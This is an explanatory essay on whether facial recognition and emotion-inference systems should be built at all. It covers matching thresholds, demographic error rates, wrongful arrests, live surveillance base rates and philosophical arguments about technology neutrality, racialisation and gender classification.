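# Should Facial Recognition and Emotion-Inference Systems Be Built at All?

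## What is being asked when someone asks whether to build these systems?

Facial recognition software matches an image of a face to an identity, or to an earlier record of the same face in a database. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, traces the technology to the mid-1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe's team marked facial landmarks on photographs by hand and used a computer to compare 20 distances between them, such as the width of the mouth. Takeo Kanade automated the marking in his 1973 doctoral thesis. In 2014, Facebook researchers trained a neural network, a program that adjusts its own internal numbers to fit examples, on about a thousand photographs of each of 4,030 people. Over the next decade, most of the industry replaced its older methods with neural networks. The software now unlocks phones, checks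 travellers at borders and searches police databases. Related products assign a person a mood or character instead of identifying them.

The ex ante question is whether anyone may develop such a system at all. People can ask it before a system exists, or afterwards as if nobody had built it yet. Most ethical writing about these products instead takes up a remedial question, which is how to correct the harm that existing systems do. The answer to the ex ante question may well differ between kinds of system, so the kinds need separate names.

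In *The Ethics of Facial Recognition Technology*, Selinger and Leong (2021) distinguish detection, characterisation, verification and identification. Detection means finding whether an image contains a face, and where; a camera that focuses on faces does only this. Verification compares a face with one stored face to confirm a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification compares a face with many stored faces to find out who someone is. Police can run it after an event, on a still from a shop's camera, or live on camera feeds as people walk past, usually checking their faces against a watchlist.

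Characterisation covers two tasks that raise different problems. Emotion inference assigns an inner emotion to a person from signals of the face, voice or body. Trait inference assigns a lasting characteristic, such as personality, sexuality or criminality, from appearance. Whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer, which someone can usually find out. A label such as "angry" or "dishonest" is much harder to check, so disputes about inference are often about construct validity (whether a measurement captures what it is meant to measure) before they reach ethics.

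### How a face becomes a match

Identification has three parts. A detector finds the face, straightens it, crops it and shrinks it, often to a square of 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show skin pores. A neural network then turns the pixels into a list of numbers called the template. During training, developers feed the network many labelled photographs of each person and adjust it until it produces similar templates for the same person and dissimilar ones for different people, whatever the lighting, expression or age. Finally, a comparator computes how similar two templates are.

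The comparator treats each template as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Some developers measure the distance between the arrows' tips, others the angle between the arrows. For templates *a* and *b*, a score that uses the angle is

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. The software declares a match when the score reaches a threshold, T. To identify a stranger, it typically computes the score against every template in the database, sorts the results and returns the highest. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance that the two faces belong to one person. Each developer uses its own scale, and the National Academies warn operators against reading scores as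 probabilities.

The choice of T determines which mistakes the system makes. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), commissioned by the British Home Office, reports test results for the algorithm in the UK's Police National Database. The testers searched for 401 volunteers in a collection of about 180,000 images. They ran 3,513 searches for people whose picture was in the collection and 3,914 for people whose picture was not.

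| Threshold | People in the collection: missed, per 1,000 searches | People not in the collection: someone else returned, per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds the right person in 8 more of every thousand searches for people who are in the database. It also raises false leads from 27 to 326 in every thousand searches for people who are not in it. These false leads fell unevenly across ethnic groups. The photographs were mostly sharp and well posed. Blur or a steep camera angle lowers the match scores for photographs of the same person, so the trade-off is worse for street footage than the table shows.

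No threshold T is correct on technical grounds alone. Almost no one who walks past a live camera is on the watchlist, so even a small false-match rate can produce many false alarms. Criminal investigators usually apply no threshold. Their software returns a ranked list of the most similar faces, whether or not the right person is in the database, and an officer has to judge the candidates. Much of the system's behaviour therefore depends on choices the buyer makes after the developer has finished.

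### Where building ends and use begins

Researchers devise and publish methods for facial recognition. Someone assembles a dataset of labelled faces, which for years meant collecting photographs from the web. A developer trains a model on the dataset, and a vendor turns the model into a product with a search screen, default settings and perhaps a camera. A police force, shop or school then deploys it. Development covers everything up to the finished product, including research and datasets. Deployment begins when an operator uses the product on people.

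The line between development and deployment is less clear when the vendor also supplies the faces to search. *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (Leslie, 2020) describes how Clearview AI gathered three billion face images, many of them scraped unlawfully from websites, and sold police forces the ability to search them. A product like this can use the same kind of matching software that unlocks a phone. Clearview's differed in its collection of images, which the company assembled as part of development, whereas a police force that searches its own custody photographs supplies the collection at deployment. Someone who objects to "building facial recognition" may therefore object to the matching software itself, or only to the means to use it on everybody. General-purpose models, which developers train for many tasks, blur the line further because they may recognise faces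 or moods even if nobody intended them to.

Deciding not to use a tool is also different from deciding not to build it. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann argued in an interview with Princeton Engineering (2021) that it is sometimes better not to use AI tools, which presupposes that somebody has built them. Bryant, Hall and colleagues (2020) titled their session at a computer science conference on fairness *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*. But De'Aira Bryant's own slide on facial and emotion recognition in American schools was headed "When Not to Deploy (Yet)", which mentions only deployment.

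### Leslie's complaint about the debate

Leslie wrote the 2020 explainer for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Most of it concerns bias, but it opens by complaining that people on both sides of the public discussion had assumed the technology was a necessary means to safety or efficiency, and argued about how to fix its problems. Leslie grants that this work is critical, but says a more basic question was overlooked: "Should we be doing this in the first place?"

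The explainer also describes how the omission happens. When politicians and vendors present the matter as a trade-off between safety and privacy, they assume the system is legitimate and leave only the terms of the trade-off open. Official guidance then concentrates on whether a given use is effective, necessary, proportionate and worth the money. Such a checklist has no obvious place for effects that build up across all uses, such as those on intimacy or people's willingness to protest.

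Leslie traces this to a sense that the technology is here to stay, and rejects that view on three grounds. It discourages forethought. It obscures who is harmed, because the spread of facial recognition brought profit and convenience to some people while violating the rights of others, and that division was not inevitable. It is also false, since people had already stopped some of the spread. By 2020 San Francisco and several other US cities had barred their police from using facial recognition, Portland in Oregon had extended its ban to private companies, IBM had announced its exit from the business, and the Court of Appeal had ruled against the system that South Wales Police used.

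These cases do not fully support Leslie's argument. Most concern sale or use, and a decision that covers development, such as IBM's, binds only one firm. British police still search faces with commercial software, the product in the table above. The bans and rulings do show that no particular deployment is inevitable. Whether anyone can prevent development is a harder question, which the events of 2020 did not settle.

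Leslie calls what the campaigners, courts and companies did "retrospective anticipation". Anticipation normally means thinking about harm before building, but here people use harm that has already happened to reopen the question of permission, which they ought to have faced earlier. Leslie calls this "not optimal", and the drawback is that by then vendors have customers and police forces are used to using the systems. The advantage over early foresight is that people can draw on evidence. In 2000, people could only guess whether police would arrest the wrong man because of a computer's match, but by 2020 police in Detroit had done so.

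### A system that passes every test

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), a satire in the form of a conference paper, addresses whether repairing a system thoroughly enough would remove the need to ask if it should be built. In it, a fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, wants to relieve hunger and population ageing by grinding old people into food. Its algorithm searches social media data for people with few connections, and computer vision picks out those who look older than 60 in their photographs. Drones then patrol for anyone in the resulting database and carry them off for processing. In the terms set out above, the system combines characterisation by age with live identification against a watchlist.

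"A Mulching Proposal" audits the algorithm against a framework then standard in its field, under which an ethical algorithm is fair, accountable and transparent. The first audit finds a bias. The algorithm selects 44.6 per cent of white men who are not transgender, but as few as 0.7 per cent of people in some other groups. The engineers add data from 3,000 more potential victims, and the rates for all groups now lie between 41 and 57 per cent. By the usual statistical standard this is a great improvement. But the rate for white men has not changed, so the company has achieved equality entirely by killing more people in the other groups.

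For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object and connects anyone who does to a human operator. Bereaved relatives have 30 days to appeal and may receive a replacement pensioner at a discount. For transparency, the drone reads out the variables behind the decision, such as the number of birthday cards received, and the company puts up warning signs and invites outside audits. In the discussion, the authors imagine a critic who says the problem is that "they're making people into sausage" and complains that the authors have treated the scheme's morality as a matter of implementation.

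The satire is a counterexample. If a murderous system can satisfy all three principles, then satisfying them is not enough to make a system permissible. A defender of the framework might reply that no sane auditor would approve the scheme, because it violates the right to life. That is true, but the right to life is a standard from outside the framework, and Keyes and colleagues wanted to show that rejecting the scheme requires one. The satire does not show whether facial recognition resembles mulching. The company's purpose is evil from the start, whereas finding a missing child is a good purpose, so an opponent of facial recognition still has to say what is wrong with the means.

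Keyes and Hutson returned to the joke with new co-authors. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) satirizes pluralistic alignment, the effort to make language models reflect the values of different communities. Its fictional product lets each community configure its own mulching policy, and a satisfied customer says, "At least we get a say in how the AI decides to kill". The imagined critics object that people may choose among versions of a system but may not choose to do without it. Hong, Eiger and colleagues say in a note that they do not regard all alignment work as evil.

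Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum had made the point without satire in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They argued that treating bias as a computational problem draws attention away from its social causes and from the question of whether to build a system at all. Fixing the bias can even make matters worse. If a face recognition system performs badly on women of colour, the obvious remedy is to collect more of their faces, but engineers who do so help make the system better at surveilling those same women.

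Calling work on bias a "diversion" is an overstatement if it means that such work always crowds out the larger question of whether to build these systems. According to Leslie, Microsoft and Amazon announced their moratoria on facial recognition in 2020 after acknowledging its links with racism and structural discrimination. Evidence gathered to fix these systems can therefore help reopen the question of whether to allow them. Powles and Nissenbaum's objection does apply to anyone who would treat a clean audit as settling that question.

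### Four claims that sound alike

"Don't build it" can be advice to a worker, a demand on a company, a proposal for a law, or a judgment about a field of research. Evidence that supports one of these may not support the others.

The claim about workers is that an individual should not take part. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) gives a parallel from architecture. After a campaign that began in 2003, the American Institute of Architects ruled in 2020 that no member may design an execution chamber or cells for long-term solitary confinement. The rule did not abolish either practice, and a prison service could still look for a designer outside the institute. Supporters of the rule can reply that what members do with their own skills matters whether or not the prison is built.

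A demand on a company is narrower in one respect, since it may single out a particular customer. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog names one seller and one buyer in the title of his essay, *Amazon Needs to Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tech for the Government*. A few lines in, he writes that the technology as a whole deserves to be "completely rejected, banned, and stigmatized". A reader could accept the demand in the title while rejecting this much larger claim.

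Fight for the Future, an American campaign group, wants the state to ban facial recognition surveillance. In an essay for BuzzFeed News, the group accused technology companies of asking for regulation to avoid a debate about whether to allow such surveillance at all. A ban on surveillance could still let people unlock their phones with their faces. Luke Stark, who compares facial recognition to plutonium, likewise argues for severely restricting the technology rather than eliminating it.

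The claim that the research should not exist applies to the earliest stage of development, when researchers create methods and datasets. Researchers have sometimes acted on a version of it. The National Academies report that several face databases assembled from the web have disappeared because of privacy and ethics concerns. One of them, Diversity in Faces, was meant to help developers make face analysis fairer.

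These claims differ in how vulnerable they are to the replaceability argument, which holds that refusing to build a system is pointless because someone else will build it. The argument is a strong objection to an engineer who resigns to prevent harm, but a very weak one to an engineer who resigns to avoid taking part in wrongdoing. It has even less force against a law banning such systems, because the law also binds the engineer's replacement, at least within its jurisdiction.

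### What would count as a justification

Anyone who makes or denies one of these claims needs a standard for what would justify building these systems. Writers on the subject use five standards, and a case Leslie reports shows how they differ. Jacksons, a chain of petrol-station shops in Portland, scanned the face of every night-time customer and unlocked the door unless the face matched a list of shoplifters and troublemakers. Portland's ban forced the chain to stop.

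Weighing benefit against harm means adding up the thefts prevented and the safety of the night staff, then subtracting the customers shut out by mistake and the intrusion on everybody else. The method needs evidence of effectiveness, but Leslie thinks vendors' secrecy makes that evidence nearly impossible to get in most cases. The method also allows large gains for some people to outweigh serious losses for a few.

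Necessity is a different test. The scanner fails it if the shop could have protected its staff by less intrusive means, such as a second employee or a serving hatch, even when the scanner's benefits exceed its harms. If no less intrusive means would work, the next test is proportionality, which weighs the intrusion against the importance of the aim. Scanning hundreds of people to keep out one shoplifter might fail this test where the same scan for an armed attacker would pass.

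Rights limit what others may do to a person, even when the total benefits would outweigh the harms. Jacksons' customers had not agreed to the scan, and on this view the shop's savings do not make up for that. Strong enough reasons can override most rights, except a few such as the right not to be tortured. Courts often decide whether a reason is strong enough by asking whether the interference is necessary and proportionate.

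Precaution deals with uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on the builder where a harm would be grave and hard to reverse. The builder must show that the system is safe enough before going ahead. Critics answer that delay also harms people if the system would have prevented crimes in the meantime. Blue Line Technology, the vendor behind the Jacksons door, was also marketing the product to housing complexes, hospitals, banks and schools, with an option for businesses to share their watchlists. A person on a shared list might be shut out of a good part of a city. A judgement about whether to develop the product would have to consider that possibility, which a calculation about one shop at night would leave out.

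## Can a technology be wrong in itself?

A common defence of contested inventions is that only a tool's users can be morally at fault. Philosophers call this the neutrality thesis. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, illustrates it with a knife, which one person may use to murder and another to peel an apple for somebody who is starving. If the thesis is true, it nearly settles the ex ante question of whether these systems should be built at all. Critics could still blame a developer for supplying a brutal police force, but they could not object to the software's existence.

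In 2014 the philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the thesis that technology is value-neutral. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) reconstructs his argument as the claim that an artefact could embody values only if people could find them by examining it, and they cannot. Pitt sees bricks, stones and pavement in a bridge, and asks what colour its values are and how much they weigh. Heyndels replies that a purely physical description leaves out an artefact's function, which is what we judge a hammer by when we call it bad. Historians and sociologists discover functions by ordinary research, and these can reveal what a designer valued. For example, some city benches have spikes that keep homeless people from sleeping there. Functions can also be unintended. In 2009 an HP camera tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's, and Heyndels argues that such a product can contribute to inequality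 whatever its makers intended.

A single bench is enough to refute the strong claim that no artefact can ever embody a value, but it leaves open whether a given product does. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) offers a usable test, under which a technology is value-laden if its design alone gives good reason to expect effects that fit a value. The test also works for bad effects, so a critic of facial recognition has to show that its design makes them likely even before anyone chooses a use.

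### Flexible and inflexible technologies

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner described two ways in which a technology can favour some people over others. In the first, a different design would have had different effects. Winner's example is the low overpasses on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly ordered so that buses, and the poor and Black New Yorkers who rode them, could not use the parkways. Bernward Joerges later disputed the evidence about Moses's motives, as Heyndels notes. Winner's tomato harvester is a safer example because it does not depend on anyone intending harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

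Other technologies are "inherently political", in Winner's phrase, because redesigning them would do little to change the power relations that come with them. An atom bomb needs a rigid chain of command under any government. Winner distinguishes technologies that require such an arrangement from those that are only strongly compatible with it. In either case, the decision to adopt the technology matters more than any later decision about its details. If power stations ran on plutonium, one of Winner's examples, the risk of theft would give governments a standing reason to vet workers, tap telephones and override the courts. Civil liberties would suffer because of the material itself, even if everyone involved meant well.

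### Stark's argument

Stark (2019), in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, uses the same element for a different comparison. Stark's plutonium is a poison with a handful of specialised uses, such as powering space probes. The argument has four steps:

1. Facial recognition software attaches numbers to a schematic version of the human face.
2. It can connect those numbers to real people only by comparing, ordering and ranking.
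3. Classifying people by numbers taken from their bodies creates racial categories or hardens existing ones.
4. These effects come from what the algorithms do, so the technology is socially toxic whatever its makers intend and however accurate it becomes.

Stark then weighs the technology's harms against its benefits, and compares giving the software to police to demolishing an office building with a tactical nuclear weapon. Stark likens using it to confirm identity online to heating homes with plutonium, because other methods work just as well. Stark concludes that facial recognition "should be banned for almost all practical purposes", and would exempt only narrow, tightly controlled uses such as aids for blind people, which the US Food and Drug Administration might regulate as it does clinical health apps.

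That exception affects how to read Stark's claim that the technology is "intrinsically" toxic. An act that is wrong in itself, such as torture, does not become acceptable under a regulator's supervision, but plutonium is acceptable in a space probe. Stark is therefore describing an intrinsic hazard, something dangerous because of its structure, and people can reasonably tolerate a hazard if the benefit is large and the controls are strict. The case for a near-total ban then depends on how much harm the software does, and most of the harm that Stark calls inherent is racial.

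### Browne's "digital epidermalization"

Stark's claim that classification creates race relies on Simone Browne, who studies the surveillance of Black people. Browne starts from the term "epidermalization", used by the psychiatrist and anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon. Her book *Dark Matters* (2015) describes it as "the imposition of race on the body" (quoted in Greene, *Digital Dark Matters*). People have to give differences in skin colour a meaning before those differences can mark someone as a slave or a suspect.

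*Digital Epidermalization* (Browne, 2010) extends the idea to identity documents and biometrics, the use of bodily measurements to establish identity. According to *Black sousveillance against 'prototypical whiteness'* (Lentin, 2017), the software turns a body into a template in a searchable database, and officials then trust the database over what the person says about themselves. The result seems objective because no human appears to be judging. One of Browne's cases is a Canadian citizen whom US immigration officials expelled to India in 2003.

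Browne finds precedents in slavery. In 1783 the British military in New York listed some three thousand former slaves in a ledger, with notes on their appearance, and only people who qualified for the list could sail to freedom. Browne also counts the branding of slaves as a biometric technology. Branding resembles facial recognition in how people used it, to sort human beings into groups and keep them in their place. Greene cautions that Browne is not claiming that facial recognition developed directly from branding irons.

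Stark goes further, writing that systems for visually classifying bodies are "inevitably and always" means of defining race. But a line he quotes from Browne is about "particular biometric systems" that favour white or light skin. Browne's article asks for "a critical biometric consciousness". Someone with that consciousness might support a ban, but would need further reasons.

### Does unlocking a phone rank anyone?

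When a phone verifies a face, the similarity score determines only whether the phone unlocks. It doesn't rank people against each other, so Stark's claim about ranking is false of verification. A police search does produce a ranked list, but the list only orders photographs by their resemblance to one face, and the order changes when police search for a different face. The racial science Stark has in mind ranked groups of people as superior and subordinate. Using the word "ranking" for both makes the software seem closer to racism than it is.

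The claim about numbers, by contrast, is too broad, because every digital photograph is a grid of numbers. Stark connects it to racism through essentialization, which means stripping away context to concentrate on particular elements. But he concedes that "Not all essentialization is racist, but all racism involves some form of essentialization". If so, showing that facial recognition essentializes people is not enough to prove that it is racist.

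A defender of Stark could point out that phones may fail more often for some people than for others. Browne attributes this to "prototypical whiteness", meaning that developers calibrate their systems to light skin, which makes everyone else a difficult case. That is a real injury, but better training data can reduce it, and Stark claimed that even a technically perfect system would be discriminatory. Heynen (2020) similarly argues in *Biometric aesthetics* that IBM's Diversity in Faces project could not overcome the contradictions of a science that inherited the nineteenth-century wish to make bodies legible. That inheritance is a good reason for suspicion, but we cannot tell from it whom a phone wrongs when it correctly recognises its owner.

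Stark also has an answer that does not depend on ranking. He calls playful products such as Apple's animated emoji "loss leaders", which accustom people to facial recognition while seeming harmless. This may well be right, but normalisation is an effect on society over time. Anyone who relies on it is arguing about the software's consequences rather than the software itself, and needs a different kind of evidence.

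### Race without a race label

The claim about racial categories is harder to judge. Developers can train a matching network on labels that don't mention race, but the network will still keep whatever helps to tell people apart. That is likely to include skin tone and the shapes of features, which people also use to assign one another to races. A second program could very probably guess a person's racial label from the template often. The National Physical Laboratory's finding that false leads fell unevenly across ethnic groups is consistent with this, although having too few training photographs of some groups could also produce that pattern.

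Still, information that allows a guess about race is not a racial category. Ordinary photographs and many surnames also carry such information. By Stark's own account, people invented racial categories and maintain them through what they do, and differences between faces do not determine who belongs to which category. If that is right, a template, which is a list of numbers, cannot contain race until somebody chooses the categories and sorts templates into them.

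Some developers do impose race on bodies in Browne's sense. Browne quotes technical papers on systems that can search for faces by the degree of a chosen feature, and Lentin asks what follows when such features include the thickness of the mouth. Another paper reports a gender classifier that was "inclined to classify Africans as males and Mongoloids as females". Stark's example is FaceApp, a photo-editing app that released filters labelled Asian, Black, Caucasian and Indian. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We’ve Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, trace such categories to the people who assemble face databases, and urge them to address the history of the classifications they use. These products and databases impose race because someone added racial categories, which are not needed to compare two templates.

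Stark's best reply is that software can also produce new categories without naming them. If false leads concentrate on one group and police act on them, officers will stop members of that group more often and come to associate them with crime. Belonging to the group then acquires a worse social meaning, even though nobody entered a racial label. This is a plausible account of how racial categories become more fixed, and an example of what Heyndels means by an unintended function. But the effect depends on police acting on the matches. The same software in a phone, or in an aid for a blind person, would not have it. In Winner's terms, identification may be strongly compatible with racist policing without requiring it.

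### Measuring bodies in general

If comparing numbers taken from bodies were enough to make a practice racist, growth charts would be racist too. They rank a child's height against other children's, which is closer to ranking people than anything a phone does when it recognizes a face.

Some critics accept part of this wider conclusion. *Biopower, racialization and new security technology* (Maguire, 2012) connects biometric security to racialization from colonial fingerprinting onwards. Din and Magnet argue that biometric technologies rely on mistaken assumptions about the biology of race, gender and sexuality. Real Life's *Controlled Measures* argues that attacking only the revival of physiognomy, or judging character from appearance, makes ordinary biometrics look respectable. Someone could consistently reject every biometric used for security, including fingerprints. But hardly anyone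 would reject growth charts, so the objection must be to something more specific than measurement.

Stark suggests a possible qualification when he describes racism as the use of statistics to divide populations arbitrarily and then to treat some groups as naturally subordinate. With that qualification, the argument no longer applies to the growth chart, or to the phone, which does not divide a population at all. Alternatively, a critic could argue, as Hartzog and Selinger do, that faces are special because people cannot easily hide or change them. That is a reason to fear identification, and it would hold even in a society that had no concept of race.

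### When the category is the product

Automatic gender recognition takes a photograph and returns "male" or "female". The classification is the product itself, so nobody has to look for one hidden inside a template. The best-known evidence Stark cites for unequal accuracy comes from tests of gender classifiers, in which commercial software did worst on darker-skinned women.

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) analysed 58 papers that worked on or tested automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading venues for pattern recognition. According to Vice, more than 90 per cent of the papers treated gender as binary and more than 70 per cent treated it as unchangeable. Of those that focused on gender, more than 80 per cent treated it as purely physiological. These assumptions exclude transgender people, whose gender differs from what others expected of them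 at birth. The proposed uses include an alarm that sounds when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom. Keyes remarks that most of the papers do not discuss what problem the technology is supposed to solve.

In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) examined ten commercial services and tested five of them on Instagram photographs of people who had stated their own gender. The services were "universally unable to classify non-binary genders", as quoted in The College Fix's *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex, not gender identity*. Two systems also disagreed about the gender of Scheuerman, who is a man, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019).

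The intrinsic argument is stronger for gender classification than for identification. A classifier with two labels is wrong about everyone who is neither a man nor a woman, and no amount of training data will change that. A third label would not help much, since non-binary people do not share a look. The software may happen to label trans men and women correctly, but it infers gender from appearance, which on Keyes's understanding does not determine gender. The error comes from how the task is specified. Face matching has no equivalent flaw, because whether two images show the same person has a definite answer.

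The College Fix instead concludes from the same study that the software recognises sex, and that critics are blaming it for failing to detect something else. This is partly right, because sex, gender and appearance match for most people, and a classifier will usually be right about them. But a camera records a face, a haircut and perhaps make-up, not chromosomes or anatomy, and two systems that gave different answers about Scheuerman cannot both have detected his sex. Keyes adds that sex itself is not neatly binary, given the range of intersex conditions.

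Gender recognition is flawed even when its purpose is kind. For International Women's Day, some ticket machines in Berlin used it to offer women a discount, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher’s nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*. A woman classed as a man would have missed the discount. *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020) stresses that people can correct someone who gets their gender wrong but cannot correct these systems. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) proposes letting users respond to the label. This is sensible, but a ticket machine that accepts a passenger's answer could ask for their gender instead of inferring it. Stark quotes a relevant rule from Sebastian Benthall, that nobody should build a machine-learning system for a decision if a better method already exists without one.

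Statistical research is the hardest case for critics of gender classification. A researcher who wants to know how much airtime women get on television news cannot ask everyone who appeared. Mislabelling one person in a large count does that person little harm, and the result might help promote equality. The count would still misrepresent trans and non-binary people, and an honest researcher would have to say so. Scheuerman and his co-authors would prefer companies to drop gender classification and use labels such as "long hair" or "make-up", which describe the picture without making a claim about the person. Those labels would suit many commercial uses, but they would not tell the researcher how much airtime women get. Gender classification therefore has a defect in every use, but that does not make every use wrong. When a product is meant to label individuals who could state their own gender,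 the defect is serious and the benefit is small, which is a good reason not to build it.

### How far the argument reaches

The intrinsic argument establishes very little against verification. A phone that recognises its owner does not rank anyone or assign anyone to a race, and its unequal errors are a reason to fix it. For identification, the argument gives reason to expect racial harm where the police already treat groups unequally, and so to be careful about who gets the software. An objection to identification itself would need a different basis, most plausibly the power to find out who any stranger is, which would grow as the software became more accurate.

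Software that sorts faces by race is open to the same objection as gender classification, and its history is worse. Emotion and trait inference also produce a label for a person as their product, so Stark's reasoning fits them better than the matching software he wrote about. His later work with Jevan Hutson on physiognomy focuses on these inferences. Whether these systems are inherently flawed depends on whether a face reveals what the label is meant to describe, which a general argument about numbers and bodies cannot settle.

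## Would accurate facial identification still be objectionable?

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which reported the tests of commercial gender classifiers that Stark cites. The paper became a standard reference in arguments about bias. Critics objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising a face, as Fussey (2025) notes in *Facial recognition*. Better evidence about face matching comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that companies choose to submit.

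NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares false match rates by sex, age and region of birth, in tables last updated in March 2025. For each algorithm, the testers set the threshold so that the software wrongly matches about 3 in every 100,000 pairs of portraits of different people, then calculate the rate for each group. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, published in spring 2026, summarises the results. The top algorithm wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 among West African women over 65. Across the ten best algorithms, the average rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men.

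The most extreme figures are the least reliable, because NIST has few photographs of elderly West African women. Some apparent false matches may also be clerical errors, where an office filed one person's photograph under two names. The chief scientist of a leading company told the Federation that the gap between racial groups is closer to 1.5 times in practice. That figure comes from a private remark by someone in the industry, whereas NIST ran more than a billion comparisons. Small samples can't explain a gap that holds for a whole region across ten algorithms, though clerical errors might explain part of it.

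Better cameras would not close the gap in false match rates between demographic groups. Poor lighting makes software miss true matches, but false matches occur even between excellent photographs, when the software rates two people's faces as too similar. This can happen if developers trained it on too few faces from a group. Some companies have narrowed the gap with successive versions and others have widened it, so developers have some control over it.

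Overall accuracy is now very good. When NIST used a mugshot to search a database of 1.6 million others, the best algorithm missed about one true match in 2,000. Results are worse when the search photo comes from a kiosk or a street camera.

### Fifteen arrests, probably sixteen

By June 2026, police in the United States had wrongly arrested at least 15 people after a false match, according to *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of them. Alain Vizcay Osorio is probably a sixteenth, since his case is in Kentucky, which was not among the states on the ACLU's June list. In November a federal judge allowed him to sue a detective over an arrest for cheque fraud, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held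 that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest.

Yu and Wessler write in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that most of the people arrested were Black. One exception was Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma. A bank investigator looking into fraud at Maryland branches emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through facial recognition software and replied with Williams's name. Detectives compared the two women's photographs by eye, thought they looked similar and obtained warrants. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

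The detectives' check was nearly worthless because the software had already selected for resemblance. If the culprit isn't in the database, a search that always returns candidates will return innocent lookalikes. A witness who sees one of them in a line-up, among people chosen at random, will tend to pick the lookalike. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that happened this way. More accurate software could make such mistakes more convincing, since it would find closer lookalikes.

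The fifteen known cases are few compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York's police alone made with the technology in its first five years. But nobody can calculate an error rate from these figures, and fifteen is a minimum, because a defendant who never learns of the search can't challenge it. The ACLU of Maryland complained in a letter that the Maryland police did not tell the court that Williams's name came from facial recognition.

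### A camera and 50,000 people

Live facial recognition produces errors differently, as an example with invented but realistic numbers illustrates. Suppose 50,000 people walk past a police camera, and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 6,000 of the others.

False alerts: 49,990 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 8

True alerts: 9

Share of alerts that are correct: 9 ÷ (9 + 8) ≈ 53 per cent

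The police could truthfully report a false-alert rate of 0.017 per cent even though an officer who stopped somebody because of an alert would be wrong almost half the time. If only one wanted person had walked past, there would still have been about eight false alerts. Fussey criticises London's Metropolitan Police for reporting error rates this way. The force has claimed false-positive rates between zero and 0.13 per cent, which sound negligible because it divides false alerts by everyone who walked past. At the coronation of Charles III in 2023, the force searched for around 9,000 people and made a single arrest.

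Bias affects who the eight people are. If a group made up a tenth of the crowd and the software falsely matched its members ten times as often as everyone else, they would account for more than half of the false alerts, even though the overall false-alert rate would look the same.

Police can reduce these harms by raising the match threshold, checking each alert and requiring independent evidence before an arrest, and better software would reduce them further. An objection based on error is therefore strong against careless policing but weakens as the technology improves. Someone who thinks facial identification is wrong in principle has to explain what would be wrong with a system that made no mistakes.

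### When the error is zero

With a perfect system, the police would find all ten wanted people and stop nobody else, but they would still have scanned the other 49,990. Fussey observes that police normally need some suspicion before they put a person under surveillance, whereas live recognition checks everybody first and then discards those who don't match. In 2019, the High Court ruled on a case brought by Ed Bridges, whom South Wales Police had scanned. The judges rejected the comparison with ordinary CCTV and held that the cameras affect the rights of everyone who passes them.

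The same perfect system that looks for ten people could name all 50,000 if the operator loaded a larger list. When the list has only ten names, a defender might reasonably say that a scan does no harm if the computer deletes it within a second, and that constables have always looked at passing faces. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has long argued that police should not have the technology "whether it is fully accurate or not" (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

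Removing errors can also directly increase surveillance, as Powles and Nissenbaum warned when they discussed collecting more faces to correct bias. *Being “Seen” Versus “Mis-Seen”* (Xiang, 2022) describes the same conflict between fairness and privacy in computer vision more broadly.

### The price of finding out a name

A person walking through a city is visible to thousands of people, but hardly any of them could find out who she is. Evan Selinger and Woodrow Hartzog call this protection obscurity. Northeastern University's *Introduction to Identification Technologies* quotes them as saying that information is safe, to a degree, "when it is hard to obtain or understand".

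People stay anonymous in public largely because identifying them takes effort. Suppose the police want to name all 10,000 people in photographs of a march. If each face took an officer five minutes, the job would take 833 hours, or about 21 weeks for one officer. No commander would spend that much time without a reason, and most would look only for the few marchers who had smashed a window. Software with access to a database of named faces could do the whole job in seconds, so the commander could identify everyone without needing a reason.

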